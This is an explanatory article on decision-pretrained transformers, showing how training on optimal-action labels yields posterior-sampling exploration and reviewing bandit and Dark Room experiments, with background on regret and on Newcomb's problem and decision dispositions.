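# Decision-pretrained transformers: how predicting optimal actions produces posterior-sampling exploration, and what that implies for decision dispositions

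## Background: exploration, learning from context and Newcomb's problem

A decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) is a neural network trained only to predict the best action in a task from a record of interactions with that task. Every label in its training data is a best action, yet the trained network explores when it is run on a new task with its weights frozen. It tries actions that may turn out to be poor and settles on a good one as results come in.

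*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method using a transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models. The paper reported that the transformer explored about as well as algorithms designed by hand for exploration. Explaining why requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and error. We also need some terms from decision theory to ask how such a system would choose when somebody has predicted its choice.

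### Bandits, regret and the need to explore

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several levers, called arms. Each arm pays out at random from its own fixed distribution, which the gambler can learn about only by pulling it. She sees what the chosen arm paid, but not what the others would have paid. William Thompson posed the problem in 1933 for clinical trials, where the arms are treatments and a doctor never observes how a patient would have fared on the other drug.

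Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give a two-armed example small enough to work by hand. Arm 1 pays 1/2 every time. Arm 2 pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing, so its mean is 3/4 and it is the better arm. Suppose the gambler pulls each arm once, and from then on always pulls the one with the higher average so far. One time in four, arm 2 pays nothing on its trial pull. Its average is then 0, against 1/2 for arm 1. She pulls arm 1, gets 1/2, finds the averages unchanged, pulls arm 1 again, and never returns to arm 2. (A bad run a few pulls later can have the same effect, so one in four understates the risk.)

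Regret measures the damage. It is the reward lost compared with always taking the best action. Write μ* for the mean of the best arm and μ(aₜ) for the mean of the arm pulled in round t. Over T rounds,

Regret(T) = [μ* − μ(a₁)] + [μ* − μ(a₂)] + … + [μ* − μ(a_T)].

The stuck gambler loses 1/4 per round on average, or about 250 over 1,000 rounds, and the loss per round never shrinks. A good learning rule has regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round goes to zero.

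She gets stuck because she doesn't see what the arm she did not pull would have paid. Foster and Rakhlin point out that if the machine displayed every arm's payout after each round, always choosing the arm with the highest average would work well. Because it doesn't, she depends on each pull for both money and data. The pull that looks most profitable now (exploiting) may give her no new information, while the most informative pull (exploring) may pay badly.

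A Markov decision process adds a changing situation, or state. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a rule for rewards, a distribution over starting states and, in the version that Lee and colleagues use, a fixed number of steps. A policy assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action, and the optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. For example, when a robot searches a dark room for a hidden goal, its position is the state, each step changes its position, and it receives a reward only at the goal. A bandit is the special case with one state and one step.

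### Three ways to choose an arm

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a gambler deciding which of three arms to pull next. Each pull pays either 1 or nothing. So far, arm 1 has paid out on 600 of 1,000 pulls, arm 2 on 400 of 1,000, and arm 3 on 2 of 5.

If she always chooses the arm with the highest average, she pulls arm 1, and will probably do so forever, because after 1,000 pulls its average hardly changes. This rule doesn't account for how little five pulls reveal about arm 3. A common fix is to occasionally pull an arm at random. These random pulls bring her back to arm 3, but just as often to arm 2, which is almost certainly not the best.

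The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule is optimistic. It picks the arm with the highest plausible reward, calculated as the arm's average so far plus a margin for uncertainty. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pulls, so arm 3's margin is about 14 times as wide as arm 1's, and the rule picks arm 3. She loses little if the chosen arm is good, and if it is bad, each pull narrows its margin, so she cannot repeat the mistake many times. With A arms and T rounds, regret grows roughly as √(AT), and Foster and Rakhlin show that no rule can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case.

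In Thompson sampling, the gambler starts with a probability distribution over each arm's true payout rate (the prior) and updates it by Bayes' rule after every pull (giving the posterior). Each round, she draws one possible payout rate per arm from the posterior and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Russo and colleagues take care to explain that the draw is a plausible long-run rate, not a plausible result of the next pull. If her prior treats all payout rates as equally likely, she now pulls the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Draws for arm 1 all land near 0.6, whereas draws for arm 3 vary widely and are the highest about 18% of the time.

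Because the draws come from her beliefs, the 0.18 chance that arm 3's draw is the highest is also the probability she assigns to arm 3 being the best arm. Thompson sampling therefore chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best, given current beliefs, and a gambler who already had those probabilities could use them to choose an arm without the draws. The same idea extends to Markov decision processes, where it is called posterior sampling. The agent draws one complete task from its current beliefs and acts optimally for it.

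The rule's regret, averaged over bandits drawn from the prior, is at most √(AT log A), which is about 37 for two arms and 1,000 rounds. The proof assumes that the bandits really are drawn from the gambler's prior.

### Learning without changing the weights

A conventional reinforcement-learning system acts, observes the reward, and learns by adjusting its network's weights. When a DPT faces a new task, its weights stay fixed. It relies instead on a record of its interactions, called the in-context dataset, which starts out empty. The network takes this record as input and outputs a probability for each action. A short program samples an action from those probabilities, carries it out, and appends the action and its reward to the record, which becomes the next input. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "in-context improvement" for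 performance that rises as the record grows.

A frozen network can still learn, because any fixed rule that maps the whole history to an action can serve as a learning algorithm, though not necessarily a good one. UCB, for example, uses the same formula in round 1,000 as in round 1, and only the counts and averages that go into it change.

It is less clear how a trained network improves in context. The usual hypothesis is that the forward pass, the single computation from input to output, carries out some reinforcement-learning algorithm. Moeini and colleagues also discuss a simpler possibility, proposed for early systems from around 2016 that did well only on tasks close to their training tasks. In this explanation, the network matches the current task to the most similar training tasks, then acts as if it were in one of them. In-context improvement is consistent with both explanations,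 so observing it does not show which is correct.

### Target, optimiser, source and learned algorithm

Phrases like "what the network was trained to do" can mean several things, and much confusion about these systems comes from mixing up those meanings.

- The training target is the output that the loss function rewards on each training example. For a DPT it is the optimal action.
- The outer optimiser is the gradient descent that sets the network's weights. It runs during training and then stops.
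- The source algorithm is a reinforcement-learning algorithm whose learning histories a network imitates. It belongs to a neighbouring method, algorithm distillation, where the training target is the next action in such a history. A DPT has no source algorithm. Lee and colleagues did use Thompson sampling to generate the records for one of their networks, but the labels were still best actions and not whatever Thompson sampling did next.
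- The learned algorithm is the rule from past interactions to actions that the trained network carries out with its weights fixed.

When a DPT explores, it does so because of the algorithm it has learned. The training target doesn't include exploration, and the outer optimiser is no longer running. A network trained on best actions therefore need not behave like the gambler stuck on arm 1, and assuming that it must confuses the training target with the learned algorithm. Similarly, in algorithm distillation, a network trained on the histories of a slow learner need not learn slowly itself.

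### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which decision theorists have studied for half a century, differs from a bandit in that the payoffs depend on what sort of chooser the agent is. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if the predictor forecast that the agent would take both. The agent knows all of this.

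According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the action that would cause the best outcome. The agent's choice can't change what is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever that box contains, so CDT recommends taking both. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the action with the best expected outcome, given that it takes that action. An agent that takes only the opaque box should expect to find $1,000,000 in it, and one that takes both should expect to leave with $1,000, so EDT recommends taking only the opaque box.

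EDT and CDT both weigh the possible outcomes of an act by probabilities, and formally they differ only in which probabilities they use. EDT uses the probability of a state of the world *conditional on* the act, so the million is likely given one-boxing and unlikely given two-boxing. CDT uses the probability that the state *would* obtain if the agent performed the act, which is the same for both acts because the prediction lies in the past. One event can be evidence for another without causing it, as when heads on one toss of a coin of unknown bias is evidence that the next toss will land heads. Usually, though, an act that is evidence for an outcome also helps cause it, as studying does for passing an exam, and then the two theories agree.

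The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. Defenders of CDT reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that even a one-boxer who gets $1 million would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to reconcile the two camps. Before the predictor makes its forecast, it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, because the disposition leads to a favourable forecast. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still maintain that one-boxing is irrational once the boxes are filled. Not everyone will be comfortable with this position, but it separates the question of what pattern of choice one should have from the question of how to justify a single act.

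Newcomb-like problems, in which payoffs depend on a prediction of the agent's action or policy, can arise without a superhuman predictor. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, gives the example of self-driving cars. Suppose a car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning, and other drivers don't know which. Careful driving may well do better in that experiment. But if the cars are always careful and other drivers know it, those drivers cut in front of them more often, and careful driving does less well. The outcome depends on the car's policy as well as on what it does at a given junction. Bell and colleagues therefore define the predictor as forecasting the agent's policy, the probabilities with which it picks each action. This definition suits software because people can estimate those probabilities by running the program,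 even if it picks its actions at random.

### Decision dispositions

A system's decision disposition is its pattern of choice in problems where decision theories recommend different actions. If a network takes only the opaque box across many versions of Newcomb's problem, with varying sums and predictor reliability, it has a disposition to one-box, whether or not it internally calculates anything like conditional probabilities.

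Research on DPTs offers a precedent for this kind of behavioural definition. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) count a transformer as a posterior sampler if its action probabilities match those of a Bayesian sampler with some prior, whether or not the network holds an explicit posterior. Networks can still fail to meet this definition, as the trained DPTs in their experiments did.

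A single choice shows very little about how a network decides. A network that always goes for the option with the most visible money would take both boxes without computing anything about causes, and only a varied set of problems would distinguish it from one that does compute causes. A system's recommendations may also differ from its choices. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes results for DTBench, a multiple-choice test of how language models reason about Newcomb-like problems. It has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about attitudes, such as whether a model recommends one-boxing. A model could recommend one box on such a test and still take both when its own choice determined the payoff. A DPT cannot show this mismatch, because it outputs only actions and states no views.

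The training target may be a poor guide to this disposition. It specifies the correct action in tasks whose payoffs don't depend on any forecast of the network's behaviour, and that doesn't determine what the learned algorithm will do in tasks where they do.

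## Why predicting the best action produces exploration

A DPT explores because its labels are chosen with knowledge of the task each record came from, while the network receives only the record. To predict the labels well, the network has to spread its probability over every action that might still be the best one. Drawing actions from that distribution is Thompson sampling.

### Training and running a DPT

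Lee and colleagues build each training example in four steps.

1. Draw a task from a fixed pretraining distribution, such as bandits whose arms have randomly chosen means.
2. Collect an in-context dataset from that task. The actions in it can come from random choice, from an expert or from another learning algorithm.
3. Draw a query state, independently of the dataset. (A bandit has only one state, so this step changes nothing there.)
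4. Label the query state with the action that the task's optimal policy takes in it.

Labelling requires privileged knowledge of the task. In practice, the labels come from the programmer's code, which created the task and can look up the answer. For a bandit, the code picks the arm with the highest true mean. For a robot searching a dark room, it uses the goal's location to pick the next move on a direct path there.

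The network M takes in the query state s and the dataset, and gives each action a probability. The loss is low if the labelled action a* received a high probability:

Loss = −log M(a* | s, D₁) − log M(a* | s, D₂) − … − log M(a* | s, Dₙ)

Here Dⱼ is the first j interactions in the dataset. Every term has the same label, so the network is trained to predict the best arm after one pull as well as after five hundred, although one pull is rarely enough to identify it.

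The trained network can run offline or online. Offline, it receives a finished dataset, and the program takes the action with the highest probability. Online, the dataset starts empty, and the program samples each action from the network's probabilities. The dataset then grows one pull at a time in a bandit, or one episode at a time in a multi-step task.

### What minimises the loss

Suppose there are only two tasks, equally common in pretraining, and that every pull pays either 1 or nothing.

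| | Chance that A pays | Chance that B pays | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | A |
| Task 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | B |

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, 500 from each task, in which the dataset is a single pull of A. The pull fails in about 100 of the examples from task 1 and 400 of those from task 2. The network sees the same input in all of these failures, but about 100 are labeled A and about 400 are labeled B.

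If the network puts probability q on A whenever it sees this input, its average loss is

−0.2 log q − 0.8 log(1 − q).

Setting the derivative to zero gives q = 0.2, where the loss is about 0.50 (using natural logarithms). An even split would give a loss of 0.69. Near-certainty in B (q = 0.01) would give 0.93, because the loss would be very large on the one example in five labeled A.

Bayes' rule gives the same number. After one failed pull of A, the probability of task 1 is

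(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2,

and A is the best arm only in task 1. So the network's probability for A equals the posterior probability that A is best. The same holds with any number of tasks. The loss is lowest when

M(a | s, D) = the sum of P(task | D) over all tasks in which a is the best action in state s.

Thompson sampling chooses each action with exactly this probability. The network computes the same probabilities in a single forward pass, which has some practical value because maintaining an explicit posterior over tasks usually takes too much computation.

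The idea is older than the DPT. In *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, Ortega and Braun (2008) took a set of experts, each built for one environment, and asked which single agent stays closest on average to the right expert without knowing which environment it is in. They measured closeness by relative entropy, which here differs from expected log loss only by a constant. The solution is an agent that randomly chooses which expert to follow, weighted by the experts' posterior probabilities, as long as it doesn't treat its own past actions as evidence.

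Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, turned this into a training method. A network with memory acts in a randomly drawn task, and the loss compares its action probabilities with those of an expert who knows the task. This training produces a Thompson sampler, which they describe as optimal for log loss but not for total reward. Lee and colleagues' version uses transformers, can train on data gathered in advance by almost any method, and has regret bounds.

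### The program has to sample

In the two-task example, a network that has seen A fail once assigns probability 0.2 to A and 0.8 to B. A program that samples from these probabilities still tries A one time in five. If the second pull of A succeeds, the probability of task 1 rises to 0.5; if it fails, the probability drops to about 0.06. The program tries A less often as evidence against it builds up, without a preset schedule.

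Given this record, a program that takes the most likely action never picks A. It would return to A only if B did badly enough, for example by failing on its next four pulls. The program can recover here because pulling B also gives some information about the task.

*Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) gives an example in which a program that always takes the action most likely to be best can get stuck. A safe arm is known to give a reward half the time. A risky arm gives the same reward either 3/4 of the time, with probability 0.2, or 1/4 of the time, with probability 0.8. The safe arm is more likely to be the best, so the program pulls it. The result gives no information about the risky arm, so the probabilities don't change and the program pulls the safe arm in every later round. If the risky arm is the better one, the program loses an average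 of 1/4 of a reward per round forever. A program that samples would try the risky arm in about one round out of five at first, and would soon learn whether it is better.

The two programs can run the same network with the same weights, so whether the system explores depends on the deployment rule as well as on what the network has learned. Lee and colleagues' choice of rules makes sense because there is no reason to sample offline, where no later decision can benefit from what an action reveals.

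### When a DPT is exactly a posterior sampler

Lee and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends the argument from bandits to tasks with several steps. Under the theorem's assumptions, for any task and any in-context dataset, a DPT and a posterior sampler that uses the pretraining distribution as its prior have the same probability of producing any given sequence of states and actions in the next episode.

- **Exact fit.** The network's output equals the true conditional probability of each label under the pretraining distribution, for every possible input. Lee and colleagues justify this with a standard result: if the true probabilities lie within a model class of limited complexity, the average squared error of the best-fitting model goes to zero as the number of training examples grows. (Trained DPTs do miss this ideal, as Chen and colleagues found.)
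- **Sufficient coverage.** Pretraining gives some probability to every input that matters, so that the conditional probabilities exist.
- **Compliant data.** Each action in the dataset depends only on the history up to that point, and not on hidden knowledge of the task.
- **Conditioning on the current episode.** The network also sees the states it has visited and the actions it has taken so far in this episode.

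The last condition changes the training procedure. The example of a robot in a corridor shows why the theorem needs it. The robot starts in the middle, and its goal is ten steps away, to the left or right with equal probability. A posterior sampler draws one of the two ends and walks straight there. A network given only the robot's position and an uninformative dataset assigns equal probability to left and right at every step. Each step is drawn independently, so the robot moves back and forth around the middle, and the chance that its first ten steps all go the same way is 1 in 512.

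Lee and colleagues fix this by adding to each training example a sequence of states labelled with the optimal actions for the same task. The network learns that if left was optimal at the last position, the goal must be on the left. When it runs, its own earlier moves take the place of these labels, so a first step to the left makes every later step go left too. The network treats its own random move as if it were an optimal label, which in this case reproduces what a posterior sampler does. The sequence starts empty in each new episode.

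A bandit episode has only one step, so there are no earlier actions to condition on, and the original procedure already matches the theorem. For longer tasks, Lee and colleagues call the original DPT a convenient approximation.

*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a DPT as implicitly forming a posterior over tasks, sampling a task, and following that task's optimal policy. This is a fair summary of the behaviour in the theorem, but nothing in the system has to sample a task. The network outputs action probabilities that already average over tasks, and the only random draw is the program's choice of an action. The difference matters in the corridor, where a system that did sample a task could keep to it without being given its own earlier moves.

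### Regret, and where the training data come from

Because an exact DPT is a posterior sampler, it inherits the regret bounds that others have proved for posterior sampling. Consider decision processes with S states, A actions, H steps per episode and rewards whose averages lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that the pretraining datasets come from uniformly random choices. Over K episodes, the expected regret grows no faster than

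C · H^(3/2) · S · √(AK),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Since K appears under a square root, the bound on average regret per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples.

The factor C accounts for differences between the tasks in pretraining and those in use. It is the largest ratio of how common a task is in use to how common it was in pretraining. If the system only faces a task that made up 1% of pretraining, C is 100 and the guarantee is a hundred times weaker. If that task never occurred in pretraining, C has no finite value and the guarantee doesn't apply.

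The second bound concerns linear bandits. Each arm has d fixed features, and its average payout is a weighted sum of them. The weights vary between tasks but are the same for every arm within a task, so pulling one arm also gives information about the others. Lee and colleagues consider pretraining data gathered by a version of Thompson sampling that ignores the features and learns about each arm separately. The bound for that algorithm grows as √(AK), where A is the number of arms and K the number of pulls, while the bound for a DPT trained on its data grows as d√K. With 1,000 arms and 5 features, that is roughly 32√K against 5√K, again leaving out constants and logarithms. This shows that the performance of the algorithm that gathered the data doesn't limit the network trained on it, though comparing upper bounds doesn't prove that one algorithm always does better than another.

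Predicting the best action produces exploration because the labels come from the true task. They teach the network how results on one arm change the chance that another arm is best, regardless of how the pulls were chosen.

Lee and colleagues prove a stronger result of the same kind, that any two compliant ways of gathering data lead to the same optimal network, as long as they can produce the same records. In the two-task example, suppose we flip a coin to choose the arm instead of always pulling A. A then fails half as often, about 50 times in task 1 and 200 times in task 2. The ratio is still one to four, so the network still learns to give A a probability of 0.2. In general, a compliant method's probability of taking a given action after a given history is the same in every task, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule.

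It doesn't cancel when the data are not compliant. Suppose an expert who knows the task gathers the data and pulls the best arm 90% of the time. A failed pull of A now appears in 90 examples from task 1 and 40 from task 2. The network learns to assign A a probability of 0.69 even after seeing A fail, because the expert's choice of A suggests that A is the better arm.

### An arm that is never the best

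So far, "exploring" has meant trying actions other than the current favourite. It can also mean choosing an action to gain information, which a DPT doesn't do.

If we add a third arm, C, to the two-task example, and it pays exactly 0.3 in task 1 and exactly 0.2 in task 2, a single pull of it identifies the task. C is the worst arm in task 1 and joint worst, or close to it, in task 2, but a planner with a hundred rounds left would still pull it first. The planner loses an average of 0.45 on that pull compared with pulling the best arm, then pulls the best arm in every later round. Thompson sampling loses an average of 0.20, 0.16 and 0.13 in its first three rounds, a total of 0.49, and continues to lose reward after that.

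C is never the best arm, so it is never a label, and an exact DPT gives it probability zero after every possible record. (A real network's output is never exactly zero, so it might very rarely pull C by accident.) The network can still learn to use the information C reveals, even though it never pulls C to get it. If some pretraining datasets contain random pulls of C, then every record in which C paid 0.3 has the label A, and the network learns to put all its probability on A when given such a record.

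Russo and Van Roy give an example of how much reward this can lose. One of K arms gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. An extra arm gives 1/(2k), where k is the number of the winning arm, so pulling it once identifies the winner. Thompson sampling never pulls the extra arm. It tries the others one at a time until it finds the winner, which for K = 100 wastes 49.5 pulls on average. A learner that starts with the extra arm loses less than 1 unit of reward in total.

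Pulling the extra arm first doesn't sacrifice any expected payout. With K = 100, its expected payout on the first pull is about 0.026, compared with 0.01 for each of the others, so even a gambler with only one pull should choose it. Thompson sampling never chooses it because it is second-best in every task and best in none. A DPT's training labels never include it either, because they record what somebody who knew the task would do, and that person would always choose the best arm.

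The alternative that Russo and Van Roy propose, information-directed sampling, weighs the cost of an action against what it reveals. In each round it minimises

(expected regret this round)² / (expected reduction in uncertainty about which action is best),

where entropy measures the uncertainty. With K = 100, the ratio is about 0.2 for the extra arm and 17.5 for any other, so the rule pulls the extra arm first.

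In a less contrived example of theirs, a shop repeatedly recommends a set of products to a customer of unknown type. If the shop knew the type, it would offer only products for that type. Thompson sampling therefore aims each set at a single type, which tests only one guess at a time. A mixed set of m products can test m guesses at once, so the shop learns about m times as fast when the customer's preferences are strong.

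The limitation comes from the training target, not from transformers. Russo, Welch and Pacchiano's *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) trained one transformer to infer the best arm from a record, with a loss much like a DPT's, and used reinforcement learning to train a second to choose pulls that would let the first answer correctly. In bandits where the average payout of one "magic" arm encodes which other arm is best, the system learned to use the magic arm's information and ended with less regret than Thompson sampling or UCB. The comparison slightly favors the system, because the standard algorithms didn't model the link between the arms and so couldn't have decoded the magic arm's payout. Russo and Van Roy's argument doesn't have this weakness, since their Thompson sampler has an exact model of what the extra arm would reveal.

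A DPT can also explore too much, because its probabilities depend on the record and not on how many rounds remain. Suppose A has failed once in the two-task example and only one pull is left. A DPT that samples still pulls A one time in five, even though the expected payout is 0.56 for B and 0.32 for A, and there is no later round in which to use what it learns.

The ideal in both situations is the Bayes-optimal policy, which maximises expected total reward over the remaining rounds and so values information by the reward it is expected to add. Russo and Van Roy note that computing this policy is infeasible for most problems, but a network can approximate it. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) found that networks with memory, trained across many prediction and bandit tasks, came to behave much like Bayes-optimal agents. On bandit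 tasks, the training target is total reward over a whole run, so the right choice can be an arm that is informative but has no chance of being the best. A DPT is instead trained to predict the best arm, so pulling an arm for its information is right only if that arm might also be the best.

### Did the training target imply exploration?

Lee and colleagues call their network's exploration emergent and stress that they never explicitly trained it to explore, but there is a short argument that it should explore.

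1. The labeller knows the task and the network doesn't, so the same record appears in training with different labels.
2. Log loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often each label accompanies a record.
3. If the data are compliant, those frequencies are the posterior probabilities that each action is best.
4. The trained network comes close to these probabilities on the records it will meet in use.
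5. The program draws each action from the network's probabilities and adds the result to the record.

The system therefore tries each action with roughly the probability that it is the best one, and gradually stops trying an action as evidence against it builds up.

Seemingly minor changes to the set-up can remove the exploration after a failed pull of A, even if the labels are still sensible actions. If the labeller saw only the record, like the network, and named the action with the highest expected payout, every label after that pull would be B, and the network would learn to choose B with certainty. If training counted wrong answers instead of using log loss, the network would do best by always naming the likelier label, which is also B.

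Optimal-action labels don't imply exploration by themselves, but they do when combined with log loss, a labeller who knows more than the network, and a program that samples from the network's output. A weather model trained on days marked either "rain" or "dry" learns to forecast a 30% chance of rain, although no day in its training data is marked "30%". Similarly, a DPT learns to predict the probability that each action is best, and the program then picks an action at random according to those probabilities.

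The fourth premise, that gradient descent brings a real network close enough to the optimum, can only be tested by experiment. The other premises are mathematics or design choices.

### Three senses of mismatch

Whether the DPT does something other than what it was trained to do depends on what one compares its behaviour with.

A DPT in task 2 sometimes pulls A, even though every example from task 2 was labeled B. Any system that predicts under uncertainty will differ from its labels in this way, and better training makes it follow this pattern more exactly, so the difference is not a sign that training went wrong.

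An exact DPT has no mismatch with the optimum of the loss, because its exploration is that optimum. A network that put 0.35 on A after one failed pull, where the optimum is 0.2, would have a mismatch, and so would one that stopped trying A too early. To detect such errors, one has to compare the network's probabilities with the correct ones, since seeing that it explores is not enough.

The third comparison is with behaviour outside the training distribution, where the loss doesn't define a correct answer. If an input never occurs in pretraining, a network can respond to it in any way without changing its loss. Even in ordinary use, a DPT meets one such input, the empty record at the start of an online run. The loss as Lee and colleagues write it covers records of one or more interactions, so it doesn't directly train the first choice. Lee and colleagues also point out that the tasks, states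 and records in use may all differ from those in pretraining. If only their frequencies differ, an exact DPT still responds correctly to each, but a real network may have learned the ones that were rare in pretraining badly, since errors on them added little to the training loss.

Newcomb-like problems never occur in training, so two networks could both reach the lowest possible loss and explore identically in every bandit, but still make different choices when someone predicts what they will choose.

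## What decision-pretrained transformers did in experiments

Lee and colleagues tested how close real networks come to the optimum, first on small bandits, where they could compare DPTs with well-understood algorithms, and then on a task where a robot searches a room. Later researchers scaled the method to hundreds of control tasks and looked for ways to train without optimal-action labels.

### Five-armed bandits

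Lee and colleagues drew the mean payout of each of five arms uniformly between 0 and 1. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to every payout, so one pull gives little information about which of two similar arms is better. The transformer had only four layers and used 32 numbers to represent each interaction. It learned from about 100,000 examples with records of up to 500 pulls. In each record, the arms were pulled at randomly chosen frequencies, which often favoured one arm picked at random. These frequencies didn't depend on which arm was best, so the data were compliant.

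The test used 200 new bandits. Offline, the network's choices were as good as Thompson sampling's and clearly better than those of two simpler rules. One of these picks the arm with the highest average. The other, the lower confidence bound (LCB) rule, is UCB turned upside down. It subtracts the margin for uncertainty instead of adding it, and so prefers arms with a long, good record. (LCB had little chance to shine here, because the records favoured bad arms as often as good ones.)

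Online, with the same weights, cumulative regret over 500 pulls matched that of both Thompson sampling and UCB.

The theory predicted the online result, provided that training came close to the optimum. The match is some evidence that it did, but regret is a coarse measure. Chen and colleagues found that DPTs could closely track Thompson sampling's performance without being posterior samplers. Theorem 1 does not quite cover the offline result, because it concerns sampled actions. The result still fits the formula for the network's probabilities, since an exact network would select the arm most likely to be best.

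Lee and colleagues then tested DPT, without retraining, on bandits with different noise levels and, separately, on bandits that paid 1 or 0 instead of Gaussian amounts. DPT still did well in both tests. The theory doesn't cover these results, because its regret guarantee requires that the test tasks occur in pretraining. An exact DPT's prediction would still be defined, because Gaussian noise could in principle produce any record of payouts, but it would treat every payout as if the noise were still 0.3. The experiments were needed to show that this mismatch hurts performance only slightly.

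### Structure that the data source ignored

The next experiment used linear bandits with ten arms and two features per arm. The records came from 200-pull runs of the Thompson sampler described earlier, which ignores the features. The network didn't receive the features either, so it had to learn from a million training examples which arms tend to be good or bad together.

DPT's regret was well below that of the Thompson sampler that supplied its records, and close to that of LinUCB, a version of UCB that receives the features as an input.

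The theory predicted this, because a compliant source doesn't limit an exact DPT. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023), a theoretical analysis of pretraining on actions, similarly concludes that training on optimal actions teaches a network to imitate Thompson sampling, even if the algorithm that generated the records performs poorly.

### Records from an expert

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a second network, DPT-Exp, on five-armed bandit records that mixed random pulls with pulls of the best arm, in proportions ranging from all random to all best-arm. They then tested both networks offline on new records in which 0%, 50% or 100% of the pulls were of the best arm.

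The original DPT continued to resemble Thompson sampling. DPT-Exp behaved more like LCB and did better than the original on expert-biased records. Pessimism helps on such records because a large number of pulls is itself a sign that the expert favoured the arm.

Theorem 1 doesn't apply to DPT-Exp, because an expert's pulls are not compliant. The theory still predicts a different network and the direction of the difference, but not a close resemblance to LCB, which computes its margins without reference to experts.

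### Searching a dark room

Dark Room is a 10 × 10 grid with an invisible goal. The robot starts in a corner, takes 100 steps, and earns a reward of 1 for each step on the goal. Lee and colleagues used 80 of the squares as training goals and kept the other 20 for testing. Each training record contained 100 random steps.

In the offline test, the network received a record of random steps in a room with one of the 20 new goals. The random steps had earned 1.1 on average, and the network earned 61.5 using that record. With an expert's record, it was nearly optimal.

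A direct walk earns 83 even when the goal is in the far corner, so 61.5 is well short of perfect. Lee and colleagues observed that the robot went straight to the goal when the record included a visit to it. The shortfall probably comes from records in which 100 random steps never reached the goal and so only ruled out the places visited.

Online, the robot started with no record and, over 40 episodes, found the new goals and learned to return to them. This result goes beyond the theory.

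- **New goals.** An exact posterior sampler with the pretraining distribution as its prior would give the 20 test squares zero probability and never set out for one of them. The network succeeded because it had learned something more general about squares and goals than the list of 80 it trained on. In this respect, being an imperfect fit to the theory helped.
- **No memory within an episode.** Lee and colleagues used the original DPT here, without the extra input that Theorem 1 requires, so the network had no information about which squares the robot had just searched. The robot could have wandered as in the corridor example, but in a room this small, with 40 episodes, it evidently didn't wander enough to matter much.

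Two variants tested other kinds of novelty. In one, the goal stayed in a corner but the actions had scrambled effects, so that "left" might move the robot up. For 20 scramblings absent from training, 100 recorded steps were enough for the network to act optimally every time. In the other variant, there were three possible tasks, and the pretraining data contained expert demonstrations of only two. Lee and colleagues then set the network the third task and gave it demonstrations of the first two. It combined parts of the demonstrated paths into a new path to the third goal, which researchers call stitching. The theory predicts neither result, and the evidence for stitching is weaker because it consists of an example path rather than a success rate.

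Miniworld replaced the grid with a three-dimensional room and the robot's coordinates with a 25 × 25 pixel colour image. Four boxes of different colours stand in the corners, and the robot earns reward only near the correct one. DPT solved the task offline from both random and expert records, and also learned it online. All four tasks appear in training, so Miniworld tests whether the method works with images, not whether it generalises to new tasks.

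### DPT against algorithm distillation and RL²

Lee and colleagues ran three other methods on the same problems. Algorithm distillation (AD), from *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), imitates another algorithm's learning histories. RL² trains a recurrent network by reinforcement learning to maximize total reward over several episodes. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, starts from scratch on each task.

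In Dark Room, DPT solved new tasks online faster than AD on average and reached a higher final return than RL². PPO made no significant progress in 40 episodes (4,000 steps), as expected, since it needs about 100,000 steps. The comparison with RL² is uneven because RL² was trained to adapt within four episodes and was scored after those four, while DPT had all 40. In Miniworld, DPT again learned more efficiently than AD and RL².

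Offline, AD did well when given expert records but worse than DPT when given random ones. Lee and colleagues attribute this to AD being trained to predict the action of a policy somewhat better than the one in the record, which is not necessarily the best action.

But DPT also had the advantage of labels from code with access to the goal's location, whereas AD learned from the histories of PPO agents that had to find the goal. To isolate the effect of the labels, Lee and colleagues trained a DPT on PPO data alone. They ran PPO for 1,000 episodes on each of the 80 training goals, took the records from its past episodes, and used the finished agent's choices as labels. This DPT performed about as well as the original and still better than AD, which used the same data, so DPT's advantage over AD doesn't depend on perfect labels.

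PPO's labels were close to optimal, because a thousand episodes is about as much experience as it needs to learn Dark Room. We therefore can't conclude from them that label quality is unimportant. Theorem 1 doesn't cover nearly optimal labels, but it takes only a small extrapolation to expect that they will produce nearly the same network as optimal ones.

A third version combined PPO's labels with random records and did slightly worse in some settings. One possible reason, suggested by *Transformers as Decision Makers*, is that records from a better algorithm can reduce the number of examples needed to learn Thompson sampling. In Dark Room, performance dropped when Lee and colleagues cut the training set to a tenth, while changing the size of the network made little difference.

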